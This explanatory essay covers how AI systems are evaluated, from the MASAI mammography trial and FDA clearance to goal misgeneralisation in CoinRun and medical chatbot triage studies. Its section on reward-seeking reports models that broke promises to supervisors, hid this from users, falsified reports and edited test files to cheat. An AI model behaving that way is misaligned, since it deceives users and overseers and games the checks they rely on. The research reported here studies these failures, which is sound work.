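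The trial supports only a limited use of the software. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists made every final decision. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. When the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram went to standard double reading. The results therefore don't show that the software could safely dismiss mammograms that no radiologist has seen.

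### What MASAI leaves open

The trial does not show how much the extra cancer detection helps patients. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer even at the favourable end of the 95% interval. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without screening. Finding them early could still save lives, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these possibilities. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* also note that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

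A good average could also hide harm to a smaller group, as in the asthma example. AI-supported screening found more cancers overall than double reading, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, and a previous study found no sign that lobular cancers get lower AI scores. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the results differed between racial or ethnic groups.

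Another programme would also have to consider how it differs from the Swedish one. MASAI tested one version of one product on images from one manufacturer's machines. Its radiologists were mostly very experienced, and they recalled few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues mention two other prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised cancer detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that the software and how radiologists used it may explain the smaller increase.

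Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a statistical upper bound, which each programme could calculate from its own data, on the cancer rate among mammograms that software would dismiss without a radiologist. They trained a model on American and Australian images and tested it on 5,997 cases from a Canadian programme. With a target of keeping 98% of cancers for review, the model could dismiss about 780 cases (13%). Even if none of those had cancer, the 99% upper bound would be about six per 1,000, close to the rate at which AI-supported screening found cancer among all women in MASAI. A programme with similar cancer rates would need many more cases to show that cancer is much rarer among dismissed mammograms than among all mammograms.

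### Testing again after a model is in use

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that hospitals should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterward. They point out that many models use information about how a hospital delivers care, so these models should not be expected to work everywhere. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want an explanation. They recommend testing a model on past records, running it silently, and then adjusting it with data from the silent period.

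Repeated testing would catch gradual changes such as EuroSCORE's growing overestimates of risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers used 2003 hospital records to build several models that predict kidney injury, then tested them on records up to 2012. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk, although AUC stayed at about 0.75. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, so choosing an interpretable one would not have prevented this.

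External validation is still useful because a hospital can't locally test every product on the market. Results from elsewhere can help it decide which ones to test.

Monitoring becomes harder when a model affects treatment. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 100 patients then have the complication instead of 200, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will predict a 10% risk for such patients. Doctors might then stop giving the treatment, and the risk would return to 20%. This is the asthma problem again, except that the model's own predictions led to the misleading pattern. A hospital could avoid it by recording who received the treatment and comparing them with similar patients who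 did not, ideally with the treatment assigned at random.

Hospitals also lack agreed rules for monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify what to measure, how often to check, what result should trigger action or who is responsible. Most of the evidence for automatic retraining comes from past or simulated data rather than live use.

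### What regulators require

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway. The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which does not require a prospective trial. The highest-risk devices go through a separate process called premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered trials. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy or similar substitutes. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had registered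 trials.

These figures probably understate how much testing has been done. The researchers found trials through links in FDA documents, some of which were not available in full. They list no trial known to have been run in a single country outside the United States, so they apparently did not count MASAI. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. On the other hand, they describe the 34 trials as prospective but class four of them as retrospective in their table.

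*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, did not start its search from FDA documents and found more trials. Of the 86 trials it reviewed, 70 reported a positive main result. That share may be high partly because researchers did not publish disappointing results. Despite these trials, most authorised devices have no public evidence that patients do better when doctors use them.

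The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans for updates, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which covers AI devices, requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices, and the FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. Reporting works best when someone notices that the device has failed. If software misses a case of sepsis, the error may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and staff may have no reason to report it.

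### Would more trials delay useful tools?

Requiring a trial for every hospital and every version would be expensive and slow. *AI as an intervention* notes the expense of randomised trials, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. If the extra detection seen in MASAI carried over to a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, that programme would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it waited for a trial. Most hospitals could not repeat the trial anyway, because they would never have enough patients to measure such a rare outcome.

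Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged requirements instead. Developers would test a device on varied past data before clearance, run a prospective study with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later run a trial that measures outcomes in at least 2,000 patients at several centres. These fixed numbers would not suit every device. A trial of 2,000 patients might be plenty for a common outcome, but at the rate in MASAI's double-reading group, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two ways of screening.

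A more practical approach is to match the new test to what has changed. A Swedish region with the same software, machines and reading rules as MASAI could rely on the trial for evidence of benefit, then use a silent trial to check that scores and recall rates are similar. A programme with different machines would also need to test the software on its own known cancers. For a new version of the software, the developer could rescore the stored MASAI mammograms and check whether cancers that the old version flagged now get low scores. This would take much less time than a new trial, though it would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores. If a programme wanted to dismiss low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them, the case for a new trial would be much stronger, because MASAI did not test that.

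## Can test results show what goal a system has learned?

The MASAI trial tested its software in the same job the software would do afterwards. This is harder to arrange for a system that acts on its own over many steps, such as a program that plays a game or a language model that writes and runs code. The system will meet situations that no trial covered, and its behavior in them depends on the goal it has learned.

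### What counts as a goal

Developers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Developers choose the reward to express the goal they intend. But training only selects for behaviour that earns reward in the training situations, and more than one goal may produce that behaviour.

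Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a system's goal by how it behaves. They call the training reward the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system earns little of this reward in new conditions but acts as if it were competently maximising a different one, which they call its behavioural objective. A system that gets stuck or acts at random doesn't count, because it has lost its abilities rather than pursued the wrong goal.

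To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a record of behaviour, τ. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward function R. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule d that aims at nothing in particular:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each reward function or rule in advance. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and the agent explanation makes its behaviour more probable. The researchers calculated both quantities for a small grid in which the goal could be any open square. When the goal moved and a program still walked to the old position, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. The method gave a 7% probability for another program, which had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

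A system can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything or representing the goal internally. There are reasons to doubt that current systems have goals in a stronger sense. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. Its apparent goal may also vary with the task. For example, a language model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but, when writing code, reason about how its work will be scored.

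### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin, the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A program generates the levels, so a tester never runs out of new ones, but the coin was always at the far right.

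Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. They had apparently learned to move right, which had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin. The task was underspecified, but agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way, so chance had little effect on the outcome. Moving right was probably easier to learn.

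The score on the new levels would not have made this obvious. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where its position was random. That is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because an agent can pick one up in passing, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters. The clearer evidence of the agent's goal was that it kept moving to the right after it had passed the coin.

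When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and more variety helped further. This improvement could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary held-out test. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in 55.5% of the levels where its position is random, it fails in the other 44.5%. When only 2% of levels have random coins, those failures lower its overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

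The variety did not have to cover every position either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But partial coverage isn't always enough. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

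In two further experiments, position was not the problem:

- **Colour and shape.** An agent learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training determined which choice was right.
- **Means and ends.** An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

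### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. After watching it behave in some way τ, the observer should update the odds by Bayes' rule:

P(coin | τ) / P(end | τ) = [p(τ | coin) / p(τ | end)] × [η(coin) / η(end)]

When the coin is at the end of the level, both goals assign the same reward to every route, so a competent agent would act the same way under either. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so watching even a million such levels doesn't change the odds.

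A few levels with the coin moved give more evidence about the agent's goal than any number of ordinary levels. Suppose that in these levels an agent that wants the coin gets it 95% of the time, and an agent that wants to reach the end gets it by accident 55% of the time. Each miss then divides the odds that the agent wants the coin rather than the end by 0.45/0.05 = 9, and three misses divide them by 729. Each success multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, so it would take about 12 successes to cancel three misses.

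Some differences between reward functions are harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which action is best. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these from differences that change behaviour only in situations not yet observed. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme example, because it is consistent with any behaviour.

Inferring a goal is harder still if the system may be bad at pursuing it. An agent that walks past a coin might be aiming for the end of the level, or it might be aiming for coins and fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. Behaviour depends on both goals and abilities, so an observer has to assume something about one to learn about the other. Even testing every possible situation would leave some ambiguity, because a system that always picks the action with the highest value of R behaves exactly like one that always picks the action with the lowest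 value of −R. The second description is implausible, but an observer can rule it out only by assuming something about how such systems work.

This ambiguity may not matter while the system stays the same, because both descriptions predict the same actions. It matters when developers improve the system. Better vision would help an agent whose goal is to collect coins but which can't recognise them, while an agent whose goal is to reach the end would only get there faster.

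### Training on a reward that another model has learned

Developers often can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. They can check the reward model on held-out answers, but low error on those answers does not guarantee that the language model will give good answers.

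Suppose the true value of an answer lies between 0 and 1. The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the answers in the test. The other 0.1% are confident, well-written and false. Their true value is 0, the lowest possible, but the reward model rates them 2. Its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which looks excellent. Yet if training pushes the language model to the highest predicted rating, it will produce only confident falsehoods.

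How low would the error have to be to rule this out? Let ε be the average error and p the share of test answers that belong to the rarest kind. For the reward model to prefer a worse kind of answer to the best one, its errors on the two must add up to at least the difference in their true values. Each of these errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least p, so

loss in true value ≤ ε / p

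In the example, this is 0.002/0.001 = 2, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. If the rarest kind of answer makes up one in a million, ε has to be below one in ten million to guarantee a loss under 0.1. Many of a language model's possible answers are much rarer than that.

This is another case of the overlap problem. Training on a learned reward moves the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, whereas a hospital's patients do not change to exploit a diagnostic model's errors. Developers can limit this shift by stopping early or by penalising large departures from the original model, but they also gain less from the parts of the reward that are right.

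### Choosing cases on which the goals disagree

A tester with two candidate goals in mind can look for a situation where they lead to different actions. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents were not pursuing it, but they might have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" was the better description.

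The agent's network also had a second part, the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect from a given position. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Behavioural tests could reveal only one of them, and the researchers found the other by reading the critic's output directly.

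Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used the same principle with a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint about which answer someone else had suggested. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. At 90%, a model that just copied the hint would do nearly as well as one that did the arithmetic.

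The model's accuracy on such questions would be weak evidence of which of these it was doing. So the researchers gave it 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when the hint suggested another. Poor arithmetic alone should affect both versions equally, so a difference between them is due to the hint.

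### Does a model serve its users or its grader?

Language models could learn a goal that was not a candidate for CoinRun agents. During training, an automated grader scores the model's output, for instance by running tests on its code. A capable model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

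Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the first style, the measure is

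(rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the alternative) − (rate of f when the preferences are swapped)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a model might then recognise the test and choose whatever the evaluator seems to want.

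An earlier design failed because it varied only one party's preference at a time. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law and adopted the style. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it scored the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to how they trained that model, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. The explanation is plausible, but the error is in the same direction as the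 study's main conclusion. Comparisons between versions of one model are safer than a claim that any single version sides with the grader, because any bias from the documents should affect all the versions.

The main comparison used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If later versions had only absorbed the documents better, those conflicts should have shown a similar rise.

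The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught about the grader | Early version | Late version |
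|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise in most cases, even though those documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only the 9% would have thought the model fairly trustworthy. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

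Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a further check with two models it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On one question of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

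The o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

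The method also requires more access than most outside testers have. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version of o3, which is impossible for someone who can only send the model prompts. They note that Samuel Marks and colleagues used artificial documents in a similar way in 2025, when studying how to audit language models for hidden objectives. Those documents described what reward models prefer, and the models that learned from them began to behave in the preferred ways.

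### Would more varied training solve the problem?

In CoinRun, putting the coin in different places, rather than always at the end of the level, taught agents to pursue it. Varying the training tasks may not prevent reward-seeking in the same way, because every task has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on all of them. When the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeking model scores higher than one that does what the developers intended.

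More diverse training could make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as it does in a mathematical toy model presented in *Physics of RL*. In that model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it was at the start.

A simpler calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that a strategy's odds rise by 10% each time it earns a reward, and that training provides 100 rewards. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn as many rewards as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the rewards come from 100 different tasks, each trick earns only one reward, while the general strategy still earns 100. The general strategy's odds then grow by a factor 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500, times larger than each trick's.

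Trying to do what the developers want is also a general strategy, and it would gain just as much from variety. Variety therefore favours both general strategies over narrow tricks. Which of the two the system learns depends on how common each was to begin with and how often the graders' mistakes reward one at the expense of the other.

Soubki and colleagues give an exact formula for how training changes a trait that the reward does not mention. Let s measure how strongly an output shows the trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be read from the output alone, the change in its average level T is

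ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with the user's guess. If an update makes these answers 7% more likely on average and the others 3% less likely, their share rises to 0.3 × 1.07 = 32.1%. The share can rise even when the reward doesn't favour agreement, if agreeing answers happened to be correct more often in training. In the arithmetic experiment, the formula's predicted changes closely followed the measured influence of wrong hints.

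The formula describes a change once the new probabilities are known, so developers cannot use it alone to predict which training tasks will produce a given trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If developers could identify the pressure behind reward-seeking, they could try to change the training instead of relying on tests to detect it.

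### How far the comparison with X-rays goes

Højmark and colleagues compare the CoinRun agent with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, which recognised the hospital an X-ray came from. Both did well on familiar cases for the wrong reason, because nothing in their training penalised it. Researchers discovered this by testing them on cases where the usual connection did not hold.

A wrong goal can do more harm than a shortcut. A pneumonia model that relies on the hospital misdiagnoses some patients, but a doctor can overrule each diagnosis. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal can use all its abilities to pursue it, so it may do more harm than an agent that has become incompetent. For example, a late o3 version that broke its promise did so to finish the task, and in one published transcript it did not tell the user.

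The two kinds of system also differ in how they respond to testing. The pneumonia model gives the same answer to an X-ray whether a researcher or a clinic supplies it, so a tester only has to find the right images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could check for reliance on chest drains by separating the patients who had one from those who did not. Testers cannot separate graded from ungraded cases in the same way for a model that may have learned to satisfy its grader, because anyone who measures its behaviour is grading it. To learn how it would act unobserved, they have to give it a test that it classifies as unobserved use.

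## Do high medical exam scores show that a frontier model is ready for patients?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now do very well on the exams that doctors take. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians.

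An exam is further from real use than most of the held-out tests described so far. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia model on X-rays of real patients. An exam question is written by an examiner, who chooses which facts to include and makes sure that one answer is best. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE, a set of tasks built from patient records and consultations, was 44.8%. The exams and BRIDGE also differ in ways other than the source of their tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to real clinical text.

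### Taking away the image

In *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, Gu and colleagues (2026) altered exam-style questions to see how models reach their answers. One set, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), combined a medical image with a short text and a list of possible answers. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On the 175 questions that clinicians judged to need the image, it scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing would give 20%.

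The model might have used a shortcut, such as a pattern in the answer options, or memorised the questions during training. Or it might have reasoned from the text, since a patient's age and symptoms can make some diagnoses unlikely even when they don't identify the right one. A doctor who ruled out two of the five options this way and guessed among the other three would score 33%, so legitimate inference could explain much of the result.

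Two further tests help to separate these explanations. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions. Replacing all four wrong options with other plausible ones lowered the score to 20%. This counts against memorisation, because a model that had simply memorised the right answer should still have chosen it from the new list. However, a model might recall an answer only when the original options appear beside it.

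The replacement test doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate inference. With the images, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% when all four wrong options were new, so the new options must have been easy to rule out from the image but hard from the text. A model that reasons from the text would lose its advantage on such questions, and so would one that had relied on patterns in the old options. Scores from doctors who answered without the images would be a useful comparison.

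Gu and colleagues also swapped some images so that a different option became correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The swap resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, because a model that ignores the image should keep giving the old answer. But 51.7% is well above guessing, so GPT-5 evidently used many of the new images. They acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. The question text was also written to fit the original diagnosis, so a careful doctor might hesitate too.

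The scoring is also flawed because it gives no credit for declining to answer, which is usually the right response when a patient's scan is missing. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, worse than guessing, because it often declined to answer.

Critics point out that the models in these tests are now generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the image tests on models from late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but the questions have also had more time to enter their training data.

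### Had the models already seen the questions?

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The test is then no longer held out, and the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Contamination is hard to rule out for language models, which train on vast amounts of public text. MedQA, the standard collection of US exam questions, is public, and outsiders usually can't search a company's training data for it.

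A simple calculation shows how much contamination could matter. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and has accuracy a on the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

If a model that scored 97.4% had memorised half the questions, it would still have answered 94.8% of the others correctly. If it had memorised 80%, it would have answered 87% of the rest correctly. A model with little medical knowledge could therefore reach that score only if contamination were nearly complete. Contamination could more easily distort comparisons between models. If Gemini had memorised 75% of the licensing questions and OpenEvidence none, the two would be equally accurate on new questions.

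Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new cases or changing old ones. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, for example, describes an audit that starts with MedQA questions a model has answered correctly, then tests whether its knowledge holds up when challenged. But even an entirely new exam would only measure how well a model performs on exams.

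### What does the 52% figure for ChatGPT Health mean?

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including advice on how urgently to see a clinician. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Across the 960 responses, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

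That figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to only four case descriptions, which covered two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. Sixteen versions of one description are not independent cases, just as several X-rays of one patient are not. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Counting these responses would lower the overall rate from 52% to 17%.

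The rate also depends on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each description to six frontier models. They rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, and varied whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely. The table shows the share of answers that under-triaged the four emergencies.

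| | Answer is a letter | Answer is free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

When they answered in free text, models typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. Two AI judges had to convert this advice into one of the four levels. They classed every miss on the patient-worded cases as "within 24 to 48 hours", the level just below an emergency. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma case required the emergency department.

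Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is safe. Each format also produced new answers, so the study can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. But 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would misdirect real patients with emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also reported a finding that doesn't depend on the scale. One case described a patient with thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Normal results don't make such a patient safer, so an irrelevant detail had apparently switched off a safeguard. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, the banner appeared for only four.

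Later chatbots still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The cases and scoring differed from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the lower rates aren't evidence of progress. Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

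### Members of the public with a chatbot

All these tests score a model's answers, but a patient's safety depends on what the patient does after reading them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

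The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full descriptions directly. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms; 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, which was hard because only 34% of the models' suggested conditions were correct. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told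 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

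The participants were imagining symptoms rather than experiencing them, and all three models are now old. A newer model that asks better questions might recover some of the missing information. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 37% of free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

### Clinicians in Nairobi

The results were more favourable when clinicians used a model at work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check each visit's records as the clinician writes them. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician can ignore, and a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.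 The clinician makes every final decision.

Independent physicians reviewed records from both groups. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The reviewers worked from written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

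In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether it was real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need to reach about 24,000 patients in each group, even if outcomes for patients of the same clinician were independent.

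How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The newer version ran automatically, and its effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

### What each kind of study can show

GPT-4o took part in the image tests, the public study and the Nairobi study. It often declined to answer when an image was missing, failed to improve ordinary people's decisions and helped clinicians make fewer errors. The studies measured different things, so these results don't conflict:

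| Study | What it measured | What a good result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Whether answers change when the evidence changes | Whether the model's advice is useful |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Advice on written cases | What patients would tell the model and do next |
| Bean and colleagues | Decisions by people using a model | Whether people who are actually ill would do the same |
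| Korom and colleagues | Errors in the records of real visits | Whether patients recover better, and whether other clinics would benefit |

The Nairobi study is the best evidence for relying on a model, but only as a check on trained clinicians in clinics like Penda's. It doesn't support giving GPT-4o directly to patients, and the public study is a reason not to. Exam-style tests can still reveal faults cheaply before anyone is at risk.

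### No single population to test on

A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector can describe the cases it will use the detector on and draw a test set from them. A general model may answer a worried parent in one conversation and summarise a surgeon's notes in the next, so its developer has no single population of cases (Q in the earlier notation) on which to estimate its error.

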